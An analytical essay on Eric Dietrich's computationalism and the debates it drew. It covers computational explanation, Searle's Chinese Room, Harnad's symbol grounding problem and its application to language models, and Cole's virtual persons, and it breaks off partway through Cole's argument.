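# Eric Dietrich on thinking machines: computationalism, Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons, and moral agency

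## What Dietrich means by computationalism

Computationalism is the hypothesis that thinking is computation. On this view, recognising food, following a sentence or proving a theorem is computing some mathematical function. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University in New York State, has defended it since the late 1980s. He concluded from it that humans and computers have the same status as bearers of meaning, and that neither makes willed choices. He later argued that machines could be moral, and more moral than people. All these claims rest on an account of what it takes for a computation to explain something.

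Dietrich came to the subject partly through engineering. He has a degree in mathematics and, according to Binghamton University, spent several years programming computers. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2017) lists three of those years in the artificial intelligence unit of the aerospace firm Martin Marietta, and names him as founding editor, from 1988, of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Dietrich's *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989) worked out how scientists explain a system by the functions it computes. *Computationalism* (Dietrich 1990), the fullest statement of the thesis, defined it and drew its consequences. Thirteen commentators, including the philosopher Paul Churchland and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, replied in the same journal in *Responses to Computationalism* (Balogh, Beakley and colleagues 1990).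 The collection Dietrich edited in 1994, *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons*, has a chapter of the same title, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Eric Dietrich*.

### Functions, procedures and Turing machines

A function pairs each permitted input with exactly one output. Doubling, for example, pairs 3 with 6 and 10 with 20. A procedure is a finite, unambiguous description of how to get from input to output in steps that a person or device can carry out mechanically. Dietrich points out that one procedure for doubling adds a number to itself and another multiplies it by 2. Many procedures can therefore realise the same function, though each procedure realises only one. Some procedures run for ever on some inputs, and computer scientists reserve the word "algorithm" for those that always halt. Dietrich commits himself only to procedures, because nobody has evidence that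 human thinking always arrives at an answer.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an exact model of mechanical calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a Turing machine as having an endless tape of cells and a scanner that is always in one of finitely many states. For each state and each symbol the scanner might read, a table specifies whether the machine writes, erases or moves one cell along, and which state it enters next. A function is Turing-computable if some such machine gives the right output for every input. According to the Church-Turing thesis, these machines can compute any function for which a mechanical procedure exists. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "mechanical procedure" has no exact definition, but computationalists accept it.

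Some functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine. The best known is the halting function, whose value is yes or no depending on whether a given program will ever halt on a given input. No single procedure can determine this correctly for every program and input.

### Computational explanation

Dietrich holds that cognition is the computation of Turing-computable functions, and he leaves it to science to find out which ones. A computational explanation of cognition must meet four requirements. It must explain a capacity, which is something a system can do regularly, such as play chess, whereas a causal law describes how one physical state brings about another. It must be systematic, breaking the large function into smaller ones from a fairly fixed stock and showing how they combine. It must be interpretive, because physical states count as numbers or chess moves only when a theorist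 interprets them as inputs and outputs. It must also be productive, so that the procedure still works for new cases.

Put formally, the theorist wants to explain how a physical system *S* computes a function *F*, and looks for two or more simpler functions such that

*F* = *g*ₙ ∘ *g*ₙ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ *g*₁

The small circle is an instruction to apply the function on its right first and hand the result to the function on its left. As it works, *S* passes through physical states, which one can number *s*₀, *s*₁, up to *s*ₙ. An interpretation function, *I*, maps each state onto a value: *I*(*s*₀) is the input to *g*₁, *I*(*s*₁) is both the output of *g*₁ and the input to *g*₂, and so on. At every step the physics and the mathematics have to keep pace:

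*g*ᵢ(*I*(*s*ᵢ₋₁)) = *I*(*s*ᵢ)

If they do, then *F*(*I*(*s*₀)) = *I*(*s*ₙ), and the system has computed *F*. The theorist must also already understand the smaller functions, since otherwise the analysis only replaces one unexplained function with several. Dietrich calls the system, interpreted this way, an interpreted virtual machine. A virtual machine is a machine defined by software, such as a word processor. It runs on hardware, but people explain it in its own terms.

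In 1990 Dietrich added productivity to his account of the year before. He introduces it with two devices that return products. Given 4 × 7, one adds up four sevens, and the other looks up the entry in row 4, column 7 of a table of products. He argues that only the adding device is a multiplier, because whoever fills in the table must already have the products, and so needs a device that really multiplies. The look-up device does compute a table look-up function, and its procedure keeps working as the table grows.

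One could object that the adding device has a finite memory, so the table could cover every problem that device can handle. Both devices would then give the same answers, and it seems natural to say that they both compute multiplication, but by different procedures. Dietrich replies that infinitely many functions fit any finite run of answers, so a theorist needs some procedure in mind that would produce multiplication to be entitled to settle on it. He concedes that if the two devices matched in answers, speed and heat, and nobody could open them, it would be reasonable to call both multipliers.

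The concession makes what a system computes depend in part on what theorists can find out and what they want explained. Dietrich accepts this and says that all explanation is relative in that way. But a thesis about what thinking *is* needs more than a useful interpretation of the thinker. In *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, Harnad (1990) based his reply on the difference between being something and being interpretable as that thing.

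### The calculator

The earlier paper has a fuller example, in which a tester must work out how a four-function calculator of unknown design operates. Typing "2 + 2" only shows the last 2. Typing "2 2 +" gives 4, so the operation apparently has to come last. The tester tries "1 2 3 4 +", expecting 10, and gets 7, as if only the last two numbers counted. "1 2 + 3 4 +" gives 3 and then 7. But "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" gives 10, so the calculator must somehow keep the result of one operation for use in the next.

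The tester's hypothesis is that it stores numbers in a stack, which works like a pile of plates that people add to and take from only at the top. Typing a number puts it on top (a push). An operation takes the top two numbers off (two pops), combines them and pushes the result. The display shows the top number.

| Typed | Stack afterwards (top on the left) |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | |
| 1 | (1) |
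| 2 | (2 1) |
| + | (3) |
| 3 | (3 3) |
| + | (6) |
| 4 | (4 6) |
| + | (10) |

A stack explains the odd behaviour. The plus sign must follow its numbers because it works on what is already there, and "1 2 3 4 +" gives 7 because 4 and 3 are on top. The tester can also use the hypothesis to predict new results. If the calculator had lost the 1 and the 2, only the 7 would remain. A stack would still hold (7 2 1), so pressing plus twice more would show 9 and then 10. Dietrich does not run that test, but predicting its result correctly would be good evidence that the tester had found the procedure rather than merely summarised some answers.

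The example also shows the role of interpretation. The tester assumed from the start that the calculator adds, and so considered "2 2 +" the interesting input and "2 + 2" the useless one. That assumption comes from our culture's use of calculators for sums, and the success of the explanation vindicates it. The tester then interpreted certain physical states as the contents of a stack, and changes in them as pushes and pops. Dietrich infers that nobody can understand a computer without giving its states meaning. He also notes that the explanation is incomplete, since it leaves out how the hardware adds two numbers once they are off the stack.

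### Computerism and cognitivism

Dietrich thinks many attacks on computationalism apply instead to computerism, a word he coined for the view that the mind works like the computers we now build. Nearly all of these computers carry out one instruction at a time, and their programs consist of simple steps that run in order, repeat in loops or jump from place to place. His examples come from the Intel 8088, a microprocessor of the period, and include an instruction that moves the contents of one location to another. Dietrich says that the brain is nothing like this and that computerism is false, and he doubts that anyone believes it. Computationalism does not require any particular design, and connectionist networks, in which many simple units work at once, also compute functions.

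Cognitivism is a more serious rival, and Dietrich thought it was by far the most common view in 1990. It restricts thinking to rational inference over sentence-like propositions. If thinking turned out to be mostly operations on vectors, for example, cognitivism would be false, but computationalism could still be true. Dietrich offers the sudden "a-ha" of creative insight as a likely example of thinking that cognitivism can't account for, because he believes no system confined to inference could have it. Cognitivism therefore concerns *which* functions the mind computes, while computerism concerns *how* it computes them, and Dietrich wants evidence to decide both questions.

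The philosopher Robert Cummins had defended the cognitivist restriction. He held that a capacity is cognitive because we can judge its exercises as reasonable or unreasonable, which requires reading its inputs and outputs as sentences. Dietrich responds mostly with mockery. He picks on Cummins's use of "surely" and calls the view a relic of logical positivism, the early twentieth-century movement that modelled knowledge on logic. He may be right that the restriction is too narrow, but Cummins had at least offered a way to tell thinking from digestion, and Dietrich rejects it without offering another.

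### Could the thesis be false?

Dietrich insists that computationalism is an empirical thesis and might be false, but he admits that by itself it predicts almost nothing. He illustrates this with two theories of how people make analogies. On one, people search memory selectively, through relations such as cause and effect, and should come up with a few plausible analogies. On the other, the search is "wanton" and takes in almost anything, so people should produce many analogies, a lot of them useless. The predictions conflict, but both theories are computational, so evidence for one over the other would not count against computationalism.

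Dietrich (2001), in *The Ubiquity of Computation*, first published in 1993, names two possible discoveries that would count against computationalism. People might turn out to compute something equivalent to the halting function, or they might routinely solve enormous instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities and for which no known procedure is quick on every long list. He grants that the second discovery would be strictly compatible with computationalism, because the function is computable, though slowly, but says it would make him reconsider. *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!*, a later editorial by DeJohn and Dietrich, drops that reservation and presents both discoveries as ways to prove the thesis false.

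The same editorial then undermines the halting test. The philosopher Jack Copeland had argued that the mind could be a machine that computes what no Turing machine can. DeJohn and Dietrich object that nobody could ever identify such a machine, since a large Turing machine could give the same results on every test. They are right about the logic, because any finite list of answers could come from some Turing machine. But the same argument implies that no list of human answers could show that people compute the halting function, the one result that would contradict computationalism outright.

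This leaves the test Dietrich proposed in 1990, which was to adopt the thesis, pursue it hard and see whether cognitive science goes better with it than without it. That is a reasonable way to judge a framework, but it is slow and requires some agreement on what would count as going badly.

Another threat to computationalism is that it may be trivially true. Anything that changes state computes, in a sense, the function that describes its changes. An object lowered into water would be computing Archimedes's principle, and a cyclist pumping up a flat tyre would be computing the ideal-gas law. In 1990 Dietrich said that this seems wrong and that computationalism cannot replace physics. He was not sure that any proposed solution works, but he set the problem aside, arguing that clear cases exist and that every science has trouble deciding how to divide up the world.

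Three years later Dietrich accepted the conclusion he had resisted, that every process is a computation. He argued that no measurement is infinitely precise, so scientists can distinguish at most as many states of a system as there are whole numbers. Some virtual machine must therefore describe the process completely, and a computer could in principle run it. The last step does not follow, because a system may have no more states than there are whole numbers and still pass from one to another by a rule that no machine can compute. No machine can compute the halting function, for example, though its inputs are only whole numbers once the programs are numbered. Even if the step did follow, the argument would show only that a computer can *describe* every process. In *Harnad responds*, Harnad readily accepted that but thought it irrelevant. Computationalism was supposed to distinguish minds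 from planets and furnaces, and it cannot do so if all of them compute.

Dietrich anticipated the charge that computationalism is empty. He replied that the claim that everything consists of atoms is not empty, and neither is the inference that this keyboard does. That is true, but nobody learns what a keyboard is from hearing that it consists of atoms. Computationalism likewise explains little about thinking until someone specifies which functions thinking involves.

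Dietrich's own four requirements would have given him a better answer here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the mild claim that every physical system computes something, which need not trouble a computationalist, from the damaging claim that almost every system computes almost everything. John Searle, the best-known critic of thinking machines, held that for any program, the molecules in a wall move in some pattern that matches it. But to find the match, someone must first work out what the program does and then pair its steps with the wall's states, much as someone must know the products before filling in a multiplication table. The productivity requirement, which rules out the table as a multiplier, should also rule out the wall as a computer of this kind.

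### The mechanistic forces of darkness

Ten years after his main statement of computationalism, Dietrich (2000), in *Cognitive Science and the Mechanistic Forces of Darkness*, called it a "theory schema", a broad outline of what a theory of mind will look like. He conceded five failures. Cognitive science had not explained how human intelligence copes with new problems and poor input, or where new concepts come from. It had not connected its account of thinking to accounts of sensing and moving, or of the brain. Its theories of human development described separate stages but not how people move from one to the next. And nobody had built an intelligent machine.

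The 1990 test would have to use these results. Dietrich thinks they came too early to count, because the field was only about forty-five years old. If the Wright brothers had failed to fly, he argues, that would not have refuted the theory of lift. The analogy is fair, but he never says how long a failure would have to last, or which one would matter most. The last of the five results has held up least well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a program's victory over one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Such successes remove an embarrassment for computationalism but do less to confirm it, because a machine that performs well by computing does not show that people do too.

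The paper's best positive argument concerns virtual machines, which come in layers. A word processor runs on an operating system, which runs on hardware, and each layer has its own methods of explanation and repair. Everything the word processor does ultimately consists of events in the chips, but nobody would explain it at that level because that would leave out everything interesting about it. In Dietrich's example, a user calls the software company about a bug, and the representative suggests a change to the software. If the repair required a soldering gun, the problem would not be in the word processor. He believes that the mind is a set of virtual machines layered in this way on the brain, and that neuroscience therefore cannot replace psychology.

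He contrasts this with the patterns in a kaleidoscope, which mirrors and coloured glass explain completely and which have no science of their own. Dietrich welcomes neural networks, dynamical systems theory (which models the mind with differential equations) and embodied cognition (which starts from the body's interactions with the world) as methods, but he suspects that their enthusiasts see the mind as being like those patterns. The comparison clarifies what a separate science of the mind would be, but it cannot show that the mind resembles the word processor rather than the kaleidoscope, which is the point in dispute.

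Most of the paper, though, is about why people dislike computationalism. Dietrich finds the attacks so fierce and the arguments so weak that he looks for another cause. He describes three that reinforce one another. First, researchers in artificial intelligence oversimplify thought by forcing it into logic; half the papers submitted to his own journal reported some logical result. Second, people wrongly suppose that computers are only logic machines. Third, people do not want to belong to the natural order. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we are a kind of ape, and now cognitive scientists say that we resemble "fancy calculators". Critics recoil from this and attack computerism, which they mistake for computationalism.

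Some critics do write this way. Dietrich quotes one who fears that people will come to understand themselves as machines and build a machinelike society to match. But disliking a conclusion doesn't make a person's argument against it bad. The diagnosis also doesn't fit the most forceful critics. Copeland's alternative to a Turing machine is another machine. Harnad agrees with Dietrich that humans do not choose, which someone protecting human dignity would be unlikely to accept, and he proposes to explain thinking by a hybrid system, part symbols and part sensory machinery. Dietrich maintained in *Some Strangeness in the Proportion* (2008) that understanding anything requires seeing it as a mechanism. Harnad and Copeland could both accept this and still deny that the mechanism is the kind of computation a Turing machine performs.

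Harnad also had an argument that can't be answered by explaining his motives. A computer can simulate heating or flying without warming anything or leaving the ground. It can also simulate transduction, the conversion of one form of energy into another that takes place in the eye and ear, without converting any light or sound. Harnad saw no reason to expect that simulating thinking would produce thinking. Dietrich answered that if computationalism is true, there is no difference between simulating cognition and doing it. That is correct, but Harnad disputes that computationalism is true. The calculator example suggests a better answer. A simulated furnace doesn't heat the room, but a machine that simulates adding 4 to 6 does produce the sum. If thinking is more like adding than like heating, Harnad's comparison fails. Harnad resists even this because he holds that the "10" on the display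 is a number only to the person who reads it.

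## Whether a computer's symbols mean anything to it

Harnad's objection goes back to John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. In *The Chinese Room*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and could not tell the writing from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. He does not know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are good answers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the boxes of symbols stand for a computer's database and the book of instructions stands for its program.

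To people outside, the room seems to contain someone who speaks Chinese. Searle, inside, understands no Chinese, although he has everything a computer would have by running the same program. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which introduced the room, he concluded that no program is sufficient by itself for thinking. He accepted that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines. But he held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's, and that running a program does not supply them. He regarded a computer as a formal symbol manipulator, a device that handles symbols by their shape alone, regardless of meaning.

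Dietrich attacked Searle's description of the computer, whereas many of Searle's other critics looked for the missing understanding somewhere other than in the man. He began by separating two things that philosophers call intentionality. The first is having content, or being about something. A thought can be about a bird, about the Grail, which may not exist, or about round squares, which cannot. The second is a system's understanding of its own representations. A road sign has content but understands nothing. The philosopher Fred Dretske had the second sense in mind when he wrote that we need to know what symbols mean to the system that manipulates them, as well as what meaning someone has assigned to them. Dietrich argued that computers certainly have content and also have part of what Dretske asked for.

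### The argument from explanation

As with the calculator, anyone who explains a system by the function it computes has to interpret its states as numbers or other values. Dietrich concludes that content is part of the explanation from the beginning, because without it psychologists would have a list of physical changes and no account of computing.

Dietrich's example is a telephone receiver, which turns electrical signals into sound waves. One could describe it entirely in physical terms, as pairing certain electrical patterns with certain waves. If it always produced the sound of "goodbye" when the signal for "hello" arrived, nothing in that description would mark this as a fault. To detect the fault, someone would have to interpret both the signal and the sound as speech, or consult the manufacturer's specification, and nobody has a specification for the human eye. Dietrich also describes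 two colleagues whose program for analysing English parsed "beef" as a form of the verb "to be" in a sentence about ground beef and onions. They could find and repair the fault only by treating the program's states as being about that verb.

Dietrich aimed this argument at the philosopher Stephen Stich, who in 1983 proposed that psychology do without content and describe mental processes by their syntax alone. Stich thought that when we say what other people believe, we tacitly compare them with ourselves by asking what state we would have to be in to say the same thing. That works for people like us, but badly for very young children or people with schizophrenia, and a science of the mind has to cover them too.

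In another argument, Stich concluded that psychology can ignore what a thought refers to. Suppose someone had made an exact physical copy of Dietrich yesterday. Dietrich can think about his dead great-grandmother because, on a common theory of reference, he has the right causal connection to her. The copy has no such connection, yet it would behave exactly as he does. Stich held that psychology should deal only with properties that depend on a creature's present internal state, and what a thought refers to is not one of these.

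Dietrich answers the argument about comparison well. To interpret the calculator, the tester needed only a hypothesis about the function it computed, and did not have to resemble it. People who had never met addition would arrive at a different theory of the calculator, but he accepts that all explanation is relative in this way. More surprisingly, he says that the duplicate computes the same function as the original, so its states have the same content and it too thinks about the great-grandmother. He adds in a note that making the copy might give it a suitable causal link to her, but he does not rely on this, and drops causal connections from his account of content. That keeps content in psychology, but his account no longer explains how a thought can be about one particular woman.

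Dietrich's account also requires very little for a state to have content. If a computational explanation of a thermostat succeeds, the thermostat's states have content, and he accepts that intentionality in this sense is almost everywhere. He does not have to say that the thermostat feels cold, a claim Harnad warned theorists not to make by fiat.

Dietrich himself points out a limit to the argument. He calls the argument epistemological, since it concerns what people need in order to understand a computer. He allows that a computer might still be a formal symbol manipulator "in some sense", though nobody could understand it as one. What people need in order to understand a computer may not be part of the computer itself.

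Later work on computational explanation narrows the result further. In *Reply to Matthen* (2014), the philosopher Frances Egan agrees that content has explanatory uses, such as keeping track of how information flows through a system. But she defines a mechanism in the visual system by the mathematical function it computes, together with its algorithm and neural machinery. She holds that what its states represent in the world depends partly on its surroundings and on what theorists want to explain. Dietrich can accept much of this, since nobody can state a mathematical function without mentioning its values. But his argument then establishes only that some states stand for numbers or other mathematical objects, not that any of them are about edges, birds or relatives.

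### What x means to the machine

Dietrich therefore offered another argument, which he intended to hold even if nobody interprets the computer. It uses Lisp, a programming language that writes the operation before the things it applies to, so that (+ x 1) calls for the sum of x and 1. The software that runs Lisp creates a virtual machine, which takes in Lisp expressions and returns other Lisp expressions. Suppose that x currently has the value 6. Dietrich reasons as follows:

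1. To manipulate a symbol formally is to manipulate it without regard to its meaning, so that nothing in the process depends on its having one.
2. The machine cannot add 1 to a letter. It has to look up the value of x, where it finds the expression "6", and it then returns "7".
3. In doing this the machine treats x as denoting "6", whatever the programmer takes x to mean.
4. What the machine does therefore depends on x having a meaning for the machine, and on which meaning it has.
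5. The machine is therefore not a formal symbol manipulator.

Dietrich concedes that for the machine, x stands for the expression "6", which is another piece of Lisp, rather than for the number six, as it does for us. He also concedes that the machine is not conscious of this meaning. He thinks his conclusion still holds, because he set out to show only that the machine's operations depend on *a* meaning.

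He makes a technical slip in saying that the expression would be syntactically ill-formed without the look-up. In Lisp, (+ x 1) is well-formed even when x has no value, though the machine reports an error when it tries to evaluate it. Correcting the slip helps his argument. The same expression yields 7 if x is 6, 10 if x is 9, and an error if x has no value, so the shape of the letter x cannot by itself determine the result.

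Dietrich also sees a purpose for this kind of meaning. No creature could have a separate function for every situation it might meet, so it needs a few functions that apply widely. Variables make that possible because the same procedure can work on whatever values they have at the time. If intentionality were just the ability to look up values, he says, we would know why a thinking system needs it.

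### Understanding one's own symbols

Searle would say that looking up a value is not understanding. In reply, Dietrich questions whether it makes sense to demand that a system understand its own symbols. He says he does not understand his own symbols. He understands the words he is writing, but those are public marks on a page, and he has no acquaintance with whatever symbols his brain uses.

He then argues that the demand leads to an infinite regress. If understanding involves symbols, a system that understands its own symbols must use further symbols to do so. If it does not understand these, it does not understand all of its own symbols. If it does, it needs a third set, and so on without end. It is not obvious that any physical system, including a brain, could do this.

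The argument's weak point is its opening supposition that understanding a symbol consists in using more symbols. Searle has no reason to grant this, since his thought experiment was meant to show that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. The regress is a problem for those who want to explain all understanding as symbol use. They can stop it by saying that at some level a system uses symbols without understanding them, but this abandons the demand that the symbols be understood.

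Dietrich considers an alternative he finds plausible, that a system need only understand a few symbols at a time, such as those it is attending to. But computers can also build symbols about other symbols. If the critic answers that people have a special inner understanding which computers lack, Dietrich replies that the critic has started talking about consciousness. The critic may also be requiring a self, since the demand seems to be for a system that conceives of itself as a lasting whole. Yet Searle and Dretske had presented intentionality as distinct from consciousness. Dietrich concludes that their notion is a "masquerading hodgepodge" of several others. He granted in 1990 that computers were not conscious or very intelligent and had no selves. He suspected that critics had noticed these real differences and misdescribed them as an absence of meaning.

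Dietrich also argued that if Searle's Chinese Room behaves exactly like a Chinese speaker but has no intentionality, then Searle has shown that intentionality is useless. Harnad replied that Searle had shown only that intentionality isn't computation. Harnad is right, because a theory of cognition has to explain understanding as well as the behaviour that goes with it. But Searle still faces the awkward question of what understanding contributes to behaviour if a system without it could behave the same way.

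### Squiggle and squoggle

Harnad tests the Lisp argument by replacing every symbol in Dietrich's own description with "squiggle" or "squoggle". The machine then evaluates a string of squiggles by finding the squoggle stored with one of them and using that instead. Harnad says that without the familiar letters and numerals, nobody would be tempted to add that the squiggle means something to the machine, which has only replaced one meaningless mark with another. The man in Searle's room could follow the same rule without learning any Chinese.

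Harnad grants that the usual interpretation of a computer program is less arbitrary than an astrologer's interpretation of the stars, because a formal symbol system must allow some systematic interpretation. But a system can allow an interpretation without containing one. The word "bird" in a book means birds because readers take it that way, whereas a person's thought of a bird is about birds without needing a reader. Our thoughts could hardly get their meaning from someone else's interpretation, since the interpreter's thoughts would have to get theirs from somewhere too. Harnad called the problem of giving symbols meaning without an outside interpreter the symbol grounding problem. His hybrid system would solve it by using its senses to pick out the things that some of its symbols stand for.

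Whether the Lisp argument survives the squiggle test depends on what "formal" means. If a formal manipulator responds only to the shape of each symbol taken alone, then Dietrich has shown that computers are not formal manipulators. But Searle's rules match the symbols in one batch with those in another, so his notion of formal manipulation already included the use of stored associations, and looking up x is an operation of that kind. Dietrich has found a real relation inside the machine, in which one symbol stands in for another and the machine's behaviour depends on which symbol it stands in for, but Searle did not deny that computers have such relations.

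Such internal relations can fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a machine only adds, and someone reads every numeral as twice its usual value. Then "6" means twelve, "1" means two and "7" means fourteen. The machine's answer is still correct, since twelve and two make fourteen, and so is every other sum it produces. Nothing in its operation favours the usual reading over the doubled one. If the machine also multiplies, the doubled reading fails unless the multiplication sign is reinterpreted too. A richer system therefore allows fewer interpretations, which supports Dietrich's view that theorists should interpret whole systems rather than single symbols. But ruling out more readings of the arithmetic still does not connect "6" with things outside the machine, such as six sheep in a field.

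Dietrich insisted that computers are as causally embedded in the world as people are, and that the information they take in is just as real. But he also held that causal connections play no part in determining content. Harnad put the two claims together and concluded that if a computer's links to the world are irrelevant to what its symbols mean, and moving symbols around creates no link to birds, then nothing connects the symbol with the bird. The thermostat has a connection that the Lisp machine lacks, since its sensor responds to the temperature of the room.

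In 1993 Dietrich answered that Harnad had begged the question by defining computation as the manipulation of symbols by rules that apply only to their shapes, which excludes meaning from the start. Dietrich said he had no idea what such rules would be in a real computer. He added that it was "almost a commonplace" that computation is fully semantical, citing two of his own papers among the evidence. The abstract of the 2001 reprint likewise describes physical computation as a semantical process. Computer scientists do assign meanings to programs. In denotational semantics, for example, they map each construct of a programming language onto a number, a truth value or some other abstract object. But that mapping is part of the scientists' theory, while Harnad was asking for one that belongs to the machine, and Dietrich does not return to the squiggles in his answer.

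Harnad replied that he recognised only one kind of meaning, the kind in the heads of conscious beings, so a defender of computation would have to show that a computer *consciously* means something. This largely confirms Dietrich's suspicion about what his critics were really discussing. By the same standard, Harnad's own proposal, grounding, does not guarantee meaning, because he admits that a robot could have grounded symbols and behave in every way as we do but still have no mind. Grounding does ensure that the connection between a symbol and its object exists outside an interpreter's head, which the Lisp example fails to do.

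### The words of language models

The argument has revived over large language models, such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. They represent words as long lists of numbers, called vectors, rather than as entries in a table like the one that pairs x with "6", so Dietrich's example does not apply to them directly. But his argument leaves the same gap for them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses a distinction drawn by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière between referential grounding, which connects representations to things in the world, and relational grounding, which connects representations to one another. The Lisp machine has a little relational grounding and, as far as Dietrich's argument shows, no referential grounding.

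Harnad has largely kept his view as the machines have improved. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which he wrote as a dialogue with GPT-4, he admits to surprise at what ChatGPT can do but denies that it understands, because it still lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words with their referents. He suggests that constraints inherent in language appear when a model learns from so much text, and that these help it perform better than anyone expected. This gives relations among words a larger role than his description of symbols as squiggles suggested, but only in explaining performance.

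*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and presents those relations as a solution to the grounding problem. People who describe a hike tend to use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they tend to encounter those things together. The pattern among the words reflects a pattern in the world, and on this account that correspondence gives a model's words their meaning. A vast web of words fits far fewer subjects than a handful of numerals does, so it constrains meaning much more than a machine's sums do. But the doubled numerals also fitted their pattern perfectly. We can't explain why "mountain" refers to mountains, rather than to something else with a matching place in another pattern, without mentioning that people were looking at mountains when they used the word, which is a causal connection of the kind Dietrich had set aside.

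*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the whole connection to human writers, who have already given the text its meaning through bodily engagement with things and through the commitments they make when they speak. On its account, a model circumvents the grounding problem by using their work, and can only subtract from the meaning it receives, as it does when it makes things up. "Only subtract" is too strong, because a model can use words that people have grounded to write a true and useful sentence that nobody has written before.

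People also rely on borrowed reference. Someone who has never seen a mountain can read a climber's letters and then ask sensible questions about mountains. Harnad can allow for this because he wants the senses to ground only some symbols, from which the others can get their meaning. The reader has seen stones and climbed stairs, whereas a model trained only on text has had no such contact with anything. Models that also take in images have more to start from, but Harnad's proposal requires a system that can use what it senses to pick out the things its words stand for.

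## The 1994 collection and the idea of a virtual person

Dietrich gathered several answers to Searle and Harnad in *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons* (Dietrich 1994), which has thirteen chapters in four parts. He wrote the introduction, "Thinking Computers and the Problem of Intentionality", and reprinted his own "Computationalism". In the part that questions the notion of intentionality, Peter Resnick compares it with phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chris Fields writes there on "virtual intentionality", and Daniel Dennett calls original intentionality a myth. The philosophers David Cole, Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland and the computer scientists Michael Dyer, Donald Perlis and William Rapaport wrote the next part, on the "natural intentionality" of machines. Leonard Angel, Charles Wallis and the team of Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Jack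 Adams-Webber wrote the last three chapters.

The contributors to Dietrich's collection did not share one theory. According to the publisher's description, one argument in the collection is that nobody will create machine intelligence without neural networks, but the general aim is to explain how computations are meaningful and how computers can be cognitive agents like humans.

The abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, mistakenly describes Dietrich's book as showing "that machines cannot think". In his own chapter, Dietrich defends the thesis that thinking is computation, and Dyer concluded in *Intentionality and Computationalism* that Searle and Harnad had left the foundations of artificial intelligence unchanged.

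Dietrich and Fields returned to these disputes of the 1980s and 1990s in *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence: The History and Legacy of the AI Wars* (2021). They wrote it with John Sullins, Bram van Heuveln and Robin Zebrowski.

### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers say that a printed word has derived intentionality because its meaning comes from its readers. Original intentionality is meaning that does not come from an outside source, such as the meaning Harnad ascribed to thoughts. Dennett denies that even humans have original intentionality.

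His example is a drinks machine that goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts an American quarter. A Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has the same weight and dimensions, puts it into the same state. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts the quarter-balboa. If the owner ships it to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, the American quarter becomes the wrong coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The state's meaning therefore depends on what people use the machine for.

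Dennett thinks that brain states get their meaning in a similar way, with natural selection in place of the owner. A state might be about food, for instance, because it helped an animal's ancestors to eat. People would then differ from the drinks machine in complexity and in how their design came about, but neither would have meaning on its own. This view makes people and computers equal by denying people a kind of meaning they had believed only computers lacked. Dietrich had reached the same equality by crediting computers with the content that people have.

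One weakness in the comparison is that the machine's state gets its meaning from its owner's intentions, whereas natural selection has no intentions. Someone who believes in original intentionality can therefore accept Dennett's evolutionary account as an explanation of how creatures came to have meaning that they did not get from anyone else. Dennett could answer that a machine with a suitable history of learning might acquire meaning in the same way. That would help the case for machine minds, but it would make meaning depend on a system's past, which is hard to reconcile with Dietrich's view that a day-old copy of himself would have the same thoughts as the original.

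Dennett also answered Searle directly. By the mid-1980s Searle had condensed his argument into three premises: programs are purely formal, syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and minds have semantic contents. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) suggested that many people accept Searle's conclusion about programs because they confuse it with the claim that no digital computer could control behaviour as quickly and intelligently as a brain does.

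Dennett thought the claim about speed might well be true. He cites an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. If neurons also used their molecules to compute, an electronic model might never keep up. Suppose two systems run the same program, but one is made of beer cans and string and takes a million times as long. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett therefore agrees with Searle that the brain's causal powers matter, but he means the power to control behaviour in real time. Searle means a power that a machine could lack even if it behaved just as we do, an idea Dennett finds incoherent. Language models have since shown that digital hardware is fast enough for conversation, which weakens the argument from speed but gives Searle no reason to change his mind.

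### Who understands Chinese?

The Chinese Room supports Searle's premise about syntax because the man in it has all the rules but no understanding. Cole asked why the man's lack of understanding should settle the question. His chapter in the collection is "The Causal Powers of CPUs", but he set out the argument about persons in "Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity". Rapaport (1990) replied to that paper in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*.

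Cole grants that Searle has proved that no computer will ever understand a language. But he argues that the computer's activity might bring into existence someone else who does understand Chinese. He calls this a virtual person, who is distinct from the computer but exists only because of what it computes. So even if the operator in the room truthfully reports that he understands no Chinese, it doesn't follow that nobody there does.

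To show that the operator could not be the one who speaks Chinese, Cole imagines a "Kornese" room. The program now has two parts, one for conversations in Chinese and one for conversations in Korean. No information passes between them, and people outside have every reason to think they are dealing with two individuals. His argument goes as follows:

1. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker are different persons.
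2. The operator is related to both in the same way, so he is identical either with both or with neither.
3. He cannot be identical with both, because they would then be identical with each other.
4. He is therefore identical with neither.

Cole adds that someone else could take over the operator's job partway through the Chinese conversation, and the speaker would still be the same person.

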